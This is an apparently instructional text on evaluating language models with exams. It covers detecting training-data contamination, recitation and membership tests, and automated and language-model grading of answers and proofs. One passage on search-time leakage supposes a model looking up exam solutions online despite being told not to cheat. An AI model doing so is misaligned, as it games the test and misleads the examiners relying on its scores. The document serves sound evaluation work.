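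### Searching the training data for the questions

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the exam. Developers usually look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. For example, if a training document and an exam question both contain "customer wait, on average, before service begins", the document is worth a closer look.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, gives a typical procedure. The developers searched every training document for runs of 8 tokens shared with any of 208 benchmarks, extended each match as far as it went, and deleted documents whose overlap score was high enough. Even in the most contaminated part of the data, only 0.026% of documents were contaminated. The developers admit that this kind of search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

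A low overlap rate is weak evidence that the exam was not in the training data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) found 26 contaminated pairs of training samples and test questions with an n-gram search. A further review of texts that were similar in meaning found 42 more, many of them verbatim or lightly reformatted problems from a 2024 mathematics contest.

Overlap searches also raise false alarms. In *SRPO* (2026), a search flagged three matches with MATH-500, but all three were stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

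NVIDIA's method adds two steps to the word search. A second program looks for passages with a similar meaning, and then a language model reads the most suspicious pairs and decides whether the training sample would give an unfair advantage. To test the method, NVIDIA disguised benchmark questions in 13 ways and counted how many it could still recognise. Word overlap alone caught about a quarter. The language model caught 87.5% of the disguised questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computer tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, with a single false alarm among 12,763 unrelated questions. With all three signals combined, the results still depended heavily on the disguise:

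| Change to the question | Found, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Found, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the last part kept | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Problem made more general | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Real searches will probably do worse. The language model can't check every pair of texts, so it checks only those picked out by steps that need less computing. NVIDIA acknowledges that the model will miss anything those steps miss.

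An examiner can't run any of these searches on a closed model. The nearest substitute is to search public text, either the live web or an open corpus. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that searches trillions of words for exact and near matches. It lists 36 benchmark questions that only the near-match search flagged. Some of these matches are contamination only in a loose sense, though. One question concerns an American law on the remains of indigenous people, and the flagged text is a passage about a famous skeleton that mentions the same law. Reading that passage would be legitimate preparation for a student.

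### Measuring how familiar the text is

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so testers can measure how well it predicts the text of an exam. If it predicts the wording unusually well, the exam may have been in its training data. Researchers call this a membership test.

The average probability is a poor signal, because most words in any sentence are easy to guess. The Min-K% test, devised by Shi and colleagues, therefore looks only at the least predictable tokens:

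Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens *x*ᵢ in *S*

Here *x* is the text, *p* is the probability the model gives each token given the tokens before it, and *S* is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If a question has 10 tokens and K is 20, *S* holds the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is the average of their natural logarithms, −3.91 and −3.00, or about −3.45. If the model had memorised the question, the two lowest probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.5, for a score of about −0.80. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

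To use the test, an examiner needs the model's probabilities for a text they choose. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial services don't provide them. The examiner also needs a comparison, since a score of −3.45 means nothing by itself. The best comparison is an exam of the same style and subject that the model can't have seen. If that exam has longer questions or rarer words, the scores may differ for that reason rather than because the model has seen the original exam.

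Researchers disagree about how well membership tests work. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, training on even one copy of the MATH test made its text much more predictable to the model, long before the score changed. But Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) cite evidence in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* that these signals become much less informative at the scale of real pretraining. That seems plausible, since one copy is a far smaller part of a frontier model's training data. A membership test also can't show whether the model has seen the solution or only the question.

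### Getting the model to recite the exam

A model gives stronger evidence of a leak when it writes out test questions that were not in its prompt. Qin and colleagues gave four pretrained models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Some wrote the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options and the answer.

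ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a larger set of graduate-level science questions that includes GPQA Diamond. The other three models recited none of GPQA-Main. ERNIE also reproduced the typo "examble" from one programming problem.

A typo like that is hard to explain without a leak. But a model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the exam. None of the four recited any MATH-500 problems, although NVIDIA had found a quarter of that set in its own post-training data. The test also works best on pretrained models, which continue whatever text they receive. With a finished chat model, an examiner can supply the first half of a question and ask for the rest, but then a good guess can be mistaken for memorized text.

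For multiple-choice exams, the examiner can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps little, because a wrong option could be almost anything. Landgrebe and Smith cite work in which some commercial models filled in the hidden option correctly.

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each score with every recited question marked wrong. On GSM8K, this lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. Most of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions and so could score at most 19.9%. It correctly answered about 86% of the questions it didn't recite (17.2 out of 19.9), so the fairer comparison is between 91% and 86%. Even the 86% may be too high, since ERNIE could have seen questions that it didn't recite.

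### Changing the wording or the numbers

The most useful test for an ordinary examiner is to write a second version of each question, put both versions to the model under the same conditions, and compare the results. This works on any model and needs no access to its training data.

The help-desk question can be changed so that there are 3 arrivals an hour instead of 2 and the average service time is 15 minutes instead of 20, which means the clerk can serve 4 people an hour. The formula λ/(μ(μ − λ)) now gives 3/4 of an hour, or 45 minutes. A model that still answers 40 has almost certainly recalled the old answer. Proof questions can also be changed. "Prove that the queue settles into a steady state if and only if λ < μ" becomes false if < is replaced with ≤, and a good answer will point this out.

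Changing the numbers in a question is generally a better test for leaked questions than rewording it. A model can easily recognise a reworded question, and its memorised answer is still correct. In experiments with models of about 3 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing worked poorly as a way to make a contaminated model's answers match those of a clean one.

The main weakness of testing with modified questions is that they may be harder than the originals. Changing the numbers can turn a simple fraction into an awkward one, and a hurried paraphrase can be ambiguous. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. They interpret this as a sign that the models are overfitted to the familiar tasks, but some of the drop could come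 from harder modifications, and the scores alone don't show how much. To guard against this, an examiner can ask a colleague to solve both versions, or write two or three variants and choose one at random.

It is best to compare the results question by question. If a model gets 36 of 40 original questions right and 32 of the variants, the drop could easily be chance if six answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. It would be much more worrying if four went from right to wrong and all four repeated the answer to the original question.

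Song and colleagues had several copies of a model each delete, rewrite and muddle parts of a question, then asked the model to answer from the combined result. If it scored better on the damaged versions than on the intact question, they took this as a sign that scattered clues had revived a memory. But scores could also improve because several rewrites give the model several chances to understand the question. The idea is interesting, but they used only 100 questions, too few to make the test reliable.

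### Comparing questions with and without solutions online

Another approach is to compare the model's performance on questions that have solutions on the web with its performance on those that don't. *QEDBENCH* did this for its 272 proof problems, which came from textbooks and qualifying exams. The researchers first reworded every problem by hand. Then they had OpenAI's o3-deep-research, a model built to search the web, look for solutions and distinguish equivalent problems from similar ones.

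The researchers found solutions online for 88 problems and none for 126. They left out the other 58, including all 19 in graph theory, because the results were unclear. According to the expert graders, the pass rate was only 1.1 percentage points higher for the problems with solutions online, a difference that was not statistically significant.

For a single model with a pass rate near the overall 67.7%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.677 × 0.323 × (1/88 + 1/126)), or about 6.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. A measured gap of 1 point is therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere from −12 to +14 points.

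A true gap of 20 or 30 points would be very unlikely to produce this result, so a model that showed such a small gap cannot have relied heavily on solutions it had seen online. But a gap of 5 or 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Since 41% of the classified problems had solutions online, even a 14-point gap would add only about 6 points to the overall score.

Pooling the five models that wrote the proofs narrows the margin of error to somewhere between 6 and 13 points. It would be just under 6 if the five attempts at each problem were independent, but they aren't, because a problem that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others.

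The weakest part of this check is the assumption that the search sorted the problems correctly. A solution can be in the training data but hard to find, for example because it is in a scanned book or on a page that has since disappeared. It can also be online but too recent for the model to have learned from it. Both mistakes shrink the gap in pass rates between the two groups. Suppose that memorising a solution raises the chance of a pass by 20 percentage points, and that a model has memorised 60% of the problems with solutions online and 30% of the others. The gap is then only 6 points, although memorisation has added more than 8 points to the overall score.

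The two groups may also differ in difficulty. The posted problems could be easier, because people tend to post solutions to standard problems, or harder, because people also ask for help with hard ones. The models were given only reworded problems, so the result provides little evidence of how they would perform on the original text.

It would also have been better to search for solutions with a model that was not being tested. The model used, o3-deep-research, was one of the five that wrote proofs.

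An examiner can use the same method on a small scale by searching for a distinctive phrase from each question, then for a description of the problem. Searching by hand in an ordinary search engine is better for this than automated searching. *BenchMarker* found that Google's interface for programs returns only some of the results a person sees, so it can miss questions that are online.

### Exams written after the model

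The cleanest solution is to use an exam written after the developer trained the model. A recent example is South Korea's university entrance exam, held on November 19, 2026. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) gave the English reading and mathematics papers to three AI products and checked the answers against the official key. A paid version of Claude Opus 5.5, set to high effort, got all 74 questions right. The free versions of Perplexity and ChatGPT got 71 and 60 right, respectively.

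Opus 5.5 was already in use in October, so it can't have learned these questions in training. But Jung doesn't say whether the products could search the web, and the official answers were public by the time of the report. Each product was tested on the exam once, and Jung notes that their settings and tools differed. Some lost marks had little to do with mathematics. Perplexity skipped two questions because it could not read a chart and a graph in the PDF files, and ChatGPT left 12 mathematics answers unconfirmed.

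This is also a school exam in a familiar format, with many past papers available. New questions prevent a model from recalling the answers, but it may still have been trained on hundreds of similar ones, just as the students had practised on them. If the lecturer of a graduate course writes much the same exam every year, a new exam may differ from past ones in little more than the numbers.

An examiner who relies on a new exam should check both the model's training cutoff and the release date of the exact version being tested. The release date is safer to rely on because the cutoff usually refers to pretraining, and later training stages may use newer material.

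Testers can also use a new exam to check whether an old one was in the training data. They give the same model last year's exam and this year's under the same conditions, and use students' marks to judge whether the two were equally hard. If students averaged 70% on both but the model scored 95% on last year's exam and 80% on this year's, last year's exam was probably in the training data.

The comparison means little without some measure of difficulty. When the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro came out, the leading models scored about 23% on its public tasks, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks were longer and harder by design, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge the added difficulty but still find the contrast striking.

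### Finding the answers during the exam

A model with web access can look up solutions during the exam, even if it hasn't memorised them. This is called search-time leakage, and a brand-new exam is vulnerable to it as soon as somebody posts the answers. Answers can also leak through the prompt, as they did through the worked examples in the 2023 MIT study.

The remedy is to cut off the model's access to the web, because an instruction to stay away from it works only if the model obeys. For its runs on SWE-bench Pro, NVIDIA closed off one source completely by removing the history of each software project, where a model could have found the later fix. It also told the model not to cheat or look for help online.

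An examiner using a developer interface can leave out the search tool. The examiner also needs to switch off any code interpreter's internet connection, since a few lines of code can download a web page. Asking the tutor for something that appeared online that morning is a good way to test the block before the exam.

If a chat product has no reliable way to turn off web search, the examiner should use questions with no solutions online and save the list of pages that the product visited. A visit to a page with the solution doesn't prove that the model copied it, but the examiner can report the score with and without the affected questions. If search can be turned off, the examiner can run the exam both ways, and the difference between the two scores gives a rough idea of how much the model relies on looking things up.

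### Private exams and open ones

Keeping an exam secret is the best protection against future leaks. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that trains it. The terms of service determine whether the company may keep the questions or train on them. Once an exam has been run on an ordinary consumer account, it is safer to assume that it is no longer private.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The physicists who audited CritPt had to write their own answer key, and readers of Scott Aaronson's blog caught a marking error in GPT-4's favour. With a private exam, outsiders have to trust the examiner on the questions, the key and the marking.

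For a single test of a few models, the best compromise is to write new questions, keep them private until every run is finished, and then publish everything. Outsiders can then check the work, and the scores stay valid for the models already tested. Later models may have trained on the published questions, so the exam can't be treated as unseen when it is given to them.

A department that wants to test new models every year can split a bank of questions at random, publish one half and keep the other private. If later models do better on the published half, contamination is the likely reason. The random split prevents the systematic differences in difficulty that complicate the comparisons in QEDBench and between the two coding benchmarks. But the bank has to be large. With 50 questions in each half and scores around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points.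 Reducing it to 5 takes about 500 questions in each half. Few courses have that many good questions, so several would have to pool theirs.

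## Checking final answers: numbers, formulas and multiple choice

An examiner can check one model's final answers to 40 closed questions against the key by eye in under an hour. Repeated runs with several models produce thousands of answers, so evaluators usually use a program instead. These programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject a surprising number of correct ones.

### How a program reads an answer

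Suppose the key to the help-desk question gives the wait as 2/3, in hours, and the model's reply ends "The average wait is 0.6667 hours." A program marks this in four steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the text. Evaluators often tell the model to put the answer in a box, using a command in LaTeX (the typesetting code in which models write formulas), and the program takes the contents of the last box. If there is no box, it may take the last number.
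2. It normalises the notation by removing spaces, full stops, dollar signs and perhaps the word "hours".
3. It parses the result, which means turning a string of characters into a mathematical object. The key "2/3" becomes a fraction that the program can calculate with.
4. It tests whether the two objects are equal.

Programs can fail to extract the final answer from a reply. If the reply ends "The average wait is 2/3 of an hour, given a service time of 20 minutes", a program that takes the last number will extract 20. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) describes a mathematics test built from Korea's university entrance exam. On questions whose answers were all whole numbers, fixed rules found a final answer in only 74.1% of 95,072 replies. Marking the other 24,641 wrong would count many extraction failures as the model's mistakes.

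Parsing can change what an answer means. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), one marking program tended to drop exponents, so that a² became a. If a program does this to both the answer and the key, it will mark a³ as correct when the key is a².

### One integral, four tests

Most of the mathematics is in the equality test. For example, a general relativity exam might ask for the coordinate r* that physicists often use in place of the distance r outside a black hole. It satisfies dr*/dr = r/(r − 2), in units that put the horizon at r = 2, and the exam asks for r* as a function of r, for r > 2. Since r/(r − 2) = 1 + 2/(r − 2), the answer is r + 2 ln(r − 2) + C for any real constant C. The answer key might give the usual textbook form, r + 2 ln(r/2 − 1), in which C = −2 ln 2.

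Here are three possible answers and the results of four tests:

| Answer | Fair mark | Exact match | Rise from r = 3 to r = 4, within 1% | Difference from key simplifies to 0 | Same values as key at r = 3, 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + 2 ln((r − 2)/2) | Right | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| r + 2 ln(r − 2) | Right | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| r + 2 ln(2 − r) | Wrong | Fail | Error or pass | Fail | Fail |

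Exact match compares the characters of an answer with those of the key, so it marks a correct answer wrong if it is written differently. It works well for whole numbers and option letters but badly for formulas.

A numerical tolerance only works when the answer is a number, so the examiner would have to ask a different question, such as how much r* rises between r = 3 and r = 4. The answer is 1 + 2 ln 2, or about 2.386, whatever the constant of integration. A tolerance of 1% accepts 2.39 and 2.4, but it also accepts 2.389, which a model could get from Simpson's rule (a standard way to estimate an area from three points) without solving the integral. A tolerance of 0.1% would reject that estimate, but it would also reject a correct answer rounded to 2.39.

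To check an answer by symbolic simplification, a computer algebra system subtracts the key from the answer and tries to reduce the difference to zero. For the second answer, the difference is the constant 2 ln 2, so the system marks a correct answer wrong. A better test for integrals is to differentiate the answer and compare the result with the integrand, r/(r − 2). This test accepts the second answer, but it also accepts the third, r + 2 ln(2 − r), which has the same derivative. Outside the black hole, where r > 2, the third answer contains the logarithm of a negative number, so it has no real value.

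Simplification can also fail to show that two equal formulas are equal, or take too long. A program can instead substitute values into both formulas and compare the results. At r = 3, 4 and 7, the key gives 1.614, 4 and 8.833, and the second answer gives 3, 5.386 and 10.219. A direct comparison would mark the second answer wrong, but the gap is 1.386 each time, so a program that allows for a constant difference will accept it. The program must also check that the constant is real, because in complex arithmetic the third answer differs from the key by the constant 2 ln 2 + 2πi for r > 2.

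*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) uses substitution to check a model's calculations while it is still writing. Its checker has separate outcomes for formulas it can't evaluate and for checks that run out of time. An exam grader should also have these outcomes, so that a person can review those answers instead of the grader marking them wrong. The paper also notes that two formulas can agree at every sampled value without being identical, as x and |x| do when all the values are positive. The values should therefore cover the whole range that the question allows and nothing outside it.

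### Math-Verify and a fault in a widely used test program

Few evaluators write their own marking program. Many use Math-Verify, a free library from the AI company Hugging Face. According to *When2Think* (2026), Math-Verify looks for the final answer using a ranked list of rules that cover both LaTeX and plain text. It then checks whether that answer equals the reference answer by comparing them symbolically and by comparing their numerical values within a tolerance.

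How reliably a program checks answers depends on its settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewrites with its default LaTeX setting and 53.8% with a setting for plain expressions. A simpler program that cleans up the text and compares the characters accepted 95.2%. With the default setting, 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures came from spaces and punctuation rather than difficult mathematics.

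These rates don't apply directly to exams, because models add stray full stops less often than Xin did. But marking programs also reject many correct answers that models write in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. It also cites a study in which rule-based checkers missed 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science.

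Xin also found one false acceptance. A program with a relative tolerance of 0.01% accepted every whole number that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because an error of 1 in 10,000 is exactly 0.01%. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was smaller. Questions about counting need exact match, because an answer that is off by one is wrong however large the number is.

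A fault in the surrounding software can do more damage than any of this. Schaeffer and colleagues found one in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used test program from the research group EleutherAI, while running their contamination experiment. The program removed the box from the answer in the key before passing it to Math-Verify, which relies on the box to find the answer. Math-Verify read the fraction 9/7 correctly when it was boxed but returned nothing for the same LaTeX fraction without the box, so a correct answer scored zero.

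The researchers noticed the problem when they marked the benchmark's own reference solutions, which scored only about 70%. They reported it, and after the developers fixed it in version 0.4.8, in August 2025, the reference solutions scored 100%. The account appeared in January 2026, with a warning that earlier scores on the affected mathematics tests may be too low. If the fault affected easy and hard questions equally, a model that solved 90% of the problems would have scored about 63%. In May 2025, the Skywork report had already called boxing the key's answer a crucial step.

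The same check takes only a few minutes on any exam. The examiner submits the reference solutions as if a model had written them and expects a score of 100%. It is worth also submitting some correct answers in unusual notation, some plausible wrong answers and a blank.

### Units, signs and other conventions

Many disputes about equality are really about what the question allows, so the examiner has to settle them in the question or the key.

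The answer to the help-desk question is 2/3 of an hour, but a program that strips units will accept "2/3 minutes" and reject "40 minutes". The question should name the unit, or the program should convert every answer to the same one.

Rounding rules need similar care. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reprints the official instructions for using a language model to grade a science olympiad benchmark. The model should allow for units and accept numbers that match after rounding to one decimal place, such as 6.69 for 6.7. This is sensible for numbers of about that size, but if the correct answer is a probability of 0.02, the rule taken literally would accept 0.04, since both round to 0.0.

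Sign conventions vary between textbooks. In relativity, the time component of the metric for the black hole above is −(1 − 2/r) in some books and 1 − 2/r in others, so the question should state which convention to use. Accepting both signs is risky, because a program can't distinguish a different convention from a sign error.

Checking formulas is harder when a function has several possible values. Most people would say that the cube root of −8 is −2, but software that works with complex numbers usually returns 1 + 1.732i, which also gives −8 when cubed. The software's results jump from one set of values to another along a line called a branch cut, so two formulas may agree on one side of the line and differ on the other. Stating the domain and testing only there avoids this problem.

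When an answer has several parts, the program has to accept them in any order but check that none is missing. One problem in *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,100 university mathematics problems, is to find when a moving particle speeds up. The answer is from time 0 to 1/2 and from time 2 onwards. A common mistake is to forget that time can't be negative and start the first interval at −1. *U-MATH* gives credit only if every part is complete and correct.

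Some questions have infinitely many correct answers. For example, any nonzero multiple of a matrix's eigenvector (a vector that the matrix only stretches or flips) is also an eigenvector. A grader can more reliably check such an answer by multiplying the matrix by the submitted vector and seeing whether the result is a multiple of that vector, rather than by comparing it with the answer key. Similarly, a grader can check an indefinite integral by differentiating it.

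A program that checks formulas by substituting ordinary values would mark a good approximation wrong. Suppose the exam asks for the average wait at the help desk when customers arrive at a rate λ just below the clerk's service rate μ. The exact wait is λ/(μ(μ − λ)), and 1/(μ − λ) is a good approximation. With μ = 3, the two differ by about 11% at λ = 2.7, by 1% at λ = 2.97 and by 0.1% at λ = 2.997. To test the approximation, the program should move λ towards μ and check that the relative difference shrinks towards zero.

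### Physics formulas as code and as trees

TPBench, a 2025 set of theoretical physics problems, asks the model to write its final formula as a short computer program. The grader runs this program on test inputs and compares the results with those of a reference program. This avoids most problems with notation, and the list of inputs can specify the units and variable names in advance. But a model with the right formula can still lose the mark by making a coding mistake.

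PHYBench gives partial credit. Its grader turns each formula into a tree of symbols and operations, then finds the smallest number of changes needed to turn the answer's tree into the key's. The relative distance *d* is that number divided by the number of nodes in the key's tree. An equivalent answer scores 100, and any other answer scores 60 − 100*d*, or zero if that is negative. For example, an answer that needs 2 changes to match a key with 20 nodes has *d* = 0.1 and scores 50.

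This kind of marking separates a near miss from nonsense, which helps when a model gets few answers exactly right. But a small change to a formula can be a large mistake in physics. Leaving out the factor 1/μ from the help-desk formula gives λ/(μ − λ), which is the average number of customers present, not a time. A careless slip and a real misunderstanding can therefore get the same score. The marking also depends on recognising equivalent formulas first. Otherwise a correct answer can score zero, as happened with the rope problem in the audit by Ansari and colleagues.

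### When a language model compares the answers

Some answers, such as the name of a compound or a condition stated in words, are hard for any program to compare. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that FrontierMath avoids them by using only answers that are numbers or objects that a computer algebra system can represent. That paper instead gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the model's solution and the answer key, and has it extract the final answer and judge whether the two match. It reports that the results are nearly identical to those of human graders.

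For this task, the grader doesn't need to solve the problem, only to recognise two forms of the same answer. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured how well graders do this. They collected 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had at least two people label every answer. The table shows how often Math-Verify and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave the right verdict:

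| Type of answer | Math-Verify | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 85.6% | 98.0% |
| Formula | 75.6% | 94.8% |
| Multiple choice | 55.0% | 99.2% |
| Text | 51.6% | 91.4% |

Math-Verify was almost useless for the last two types, because a grader that failed every answer would be right half the time. The language models often marked correct answers wrong when the student model listed values in a different order from the key or left a formula unsimplified. Without the key, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

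A second, harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five language models had split three to two. On this set, gpt-oss-120b graded 87.9% of the answers correctly, Math-Verify 76.0% and GPT-4o 72.6%. Because 709 of the answers were wrong, a grader that failed everything would have scored 70.9%, only 5.1 points below Math-Verify and 1.7 below GPT-4o.

Chernyshev and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately. They took 271 problems from *U-MATH* that were hard to mark, had four models solve each one, and gave the 1,084 solutions to language models to grade against the key. One of the problems is an integral whose answer can be written as cot⁶(10x)/63 + cot⁴(10x)/42 or as csc⁶(10x)/63 − csc⁴(10x)/42. The two look quite different but differ only by a constant, 1/126. The graders, all released by early 2025, had these error rates:

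| Grader | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| o3-mini | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 10.5% |

Models that were better at solving problems were not always better at grading them. The mathematics-specialised version of Qwen2.5-72B solved 68.7% of the text problems, compared with 58.9% for the general version. But it also marked 33.2% of wrong solutions as correct, compared with 25.8% for the general version.

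Ordinary exam answers are easier to mark, and newer models are better at marking them. In *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with human judgement in 99% of 1,000 random cases. In *KCSAT-ML*, GPT-5 agreed with rule-based marking on 99.31% of the answers that the rules could extract. GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in the other 132. *KCSAT-ML* reports no systematic tendency, but a ratio of nearly three to one looks like a slight lean towards passing. The effect is tiny here, and the answers were all whole numbers, so the result is little evidence of how well GPT-5 marks formulas.

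Language models used as graders can also make mistakes that an ordinary program would not. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which models accepted replies that contained only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty replies and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. An exam reply is unlikely to be a lone colon, but it may stop after its opening words if the model runs out of tokens. A simple program should catch such replies before they reach a model grader.

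Using both kinds of grader takes the least work of any reliable method. A program marks every answer first, and the answers it passes need no further check, because on mathematics those passes are seldom wrong. A language model or a person then checks only the answers that the program rejected or couldn't read. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) used Llama-3-70B for this second stage, and the model's verdicts agreed with a human's in more than 95 of 100 cases checked. For a single course exam, the examiner can read all the rejected answers personally.

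### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Marking final answers, even perfectly, doesn't show how the model reached them. In the help-desk question, 2 people arrive an hour and the clerk can serve 3, so the clerk is busy λ/μ = 2/3 of the time. A model that mistakes this fraction for the wait in hours will answer 40 minutes, which is correct, and get full marks. The fraction equals the wait in hours whenever μ − λ = 1, so changing the numbers to 3 arrivals and 4 services wouldn't reveal the mistake. Changing them to 2 arrivals and 4 services would, because the correct wait is then 15 minutes and the wrong method gives 30.

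Errors can also cancel. In the black hole question, a model might rewrite 2/(r − 2) as 2/(2 − r), losing a minus sign. If it then integrates this to 2 ln|2 − r|, it loses a second minus sign and arrives at a correct answer.

Multiple choice lets a model gain points by guessing. A model that can solve 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random will score about 70%. The usual correction is (*s* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*), where *s* is the score and *k* the number of options, which turns 70% back into 60%. But it assumes random guessing, and a model that can rule out two options will guess correctly more often. The options can also change the task. For example, a model given four candidates for r* can differentiate each one instead of solving the integral.

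Some questions need hardly any reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question that asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. A model can choose the correct option, "populated areas", because "populated" is associated with "people".

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often a correct answer comes with a faulty argument. Thirteen judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 5,062 solutions by language models as correct or incorrect. For one part of the collection, the researchers asked models for full solutions to 112 competition problems with final answers, kept only the solutions with the correct final answer, and had the judges mark the argument. When the argument had to be correct too, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8%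 of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

The gap between the two models matters more than either figure. A test of final answers alone would miss most of it, and a student who reads the tutor's working would be much better off with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dekoninck and colleagues also estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, based on the 90.4% agreement between two judges who marked the same solution. If judges were as likely to reject a sound argument as to accept a faulty one, the true share of correct answers with faulty arguments would be about 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for o3.

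A faulty argument doesn't mean the model guessed, since the judges could also fail a solution for leaving out too much. Both models date from 2025, and most problems in the collection are at school level, so the percentages may be quite different for a current model on a graduate exam. An examiner can roughly estimate the share of faulty arguments by reading the working behind 20 randomly chosen correct answers. If all 20 are sound, the true share is probably below 14%.

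## Marking schemes and expert grades for proofs and derivations

Somebody has to read a proof or derivation to mark it, and at graduate level that usually means an expert. Researchers also judge automated graders by how closely they match expert marks. If the experts mark inconsistently, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is the program's error or an expert's.

### Writing a marking scheme

Evan Chen, who writes marking schemes for an American mathematics olympiad, recommends that a scheme contain three lists: progress that earns points, observations that earn nothing, and point deductions. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) adopts this layout for competition problems. One of its schemes divides 7 points among four steps of a proof about polynomials. It caps the total at 5 if the proof of a key lemma (a smaller result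 that the main proof relies on) is flawed, takes off 1 point for a minor gap, and gives nothing for merely stating a theorem.

The list of things that earn no points is easy to leave out. Language models drafted the marking schemes for this study, and the experts who reviewed early drafts complained most about points for stating a lemma, definition or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. A language model can quote the right formula for almost any exam question, so it would earn points under such a scheme even if it couldn't solve the problem.

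### One derivation, two marks

Suppose an exam offers 10 points for deriving the average wait at the help desk. On average, λ = 2 customers arrive an hour and the clerk can serve μ = 3 an hour, so ρ = λ/μ = 2/3. A model correctly shows that the probability of *n* customers being present is ρⁿ*p*₀, where *p*₀ is the probability that the desk is empty. These probabilities must add up to 1, which gives *p*₀ = 1 − ρ = 1/3. But the model starts the sum at *n* = 1 instead of *n* = 0 and gets *p*₀ = 1/2.

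It makes no new mistakes after that, but the wrong value carries forward. The average number of customers present, *p*₀ρ/(1 − ρ)², comes out as 3 instead of 2, and the wait as 60 minutes instead of 40. The model also doesn't state that the derivation requires λ < μ.

A strict scheme might give points only for correct results. A generous one might penalise the error once and give full credit for later steps that follow correctly from the wrong value:

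| Step | Points | The model's work | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the probabilities in terms of *p*₀ | 3 | Correct | 3 | 3 |
| Find *p*₀ | 2 | Right method, sum starts in the wrong place | 0 | 1 |
| Find the average number present | 2 | Follows from the wrong *p*₀ | 0 | 2 |
| Multiply by the average service time | 2 | Follows from the wrong number | 0 | 2 |
| State that λ < μ | 1 | Missing | 0 | 0 |
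| Total | 10 | | 3 | 8 |

The same page of work gets 30% under a strict marking scheme or 80% under a generous one. The strict mark is more useful to someone who needs correct results, while the generous mark is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of the method the model can use correctly.

Carried-forward marks take more work because the grader has to redo the later steps with the wrong value. Looking only at the last line would be misleading here, because the correct total time at the desk, including service, is also 60 minutes. A hurried grader might conclude that the model had answered a different question.

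The rule also needs limits. An examiner may want to withhold later points if the error made the rest of the problem much easier, or if it led to an impossible result that the model should have flagged, such as the probabilities here, which add up to 1.5.

### Fatal errors and repairable ones

The hardest decision in grading a proof is often whether an error is fatal. A reasonable test is whether the grader could repair it in a line or two without adding a new idea.

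Suppose a proof about the help desk says that ρⁿ tends to zero when λ < μ, and that the sum of all the ρⁿ is therefore finite. This reasoning is invalid, because the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also tend to zero, but their sum grows without limit. The conclusion is still true, and the student can repair the proof by saying that the ρⁿ form a geometric series with a ratio below 1. A grader might deduct one point out of seven for this error in a queueing course, but could deduct most of the points in a course on infinite series, because the student has misunderstood the main topic.

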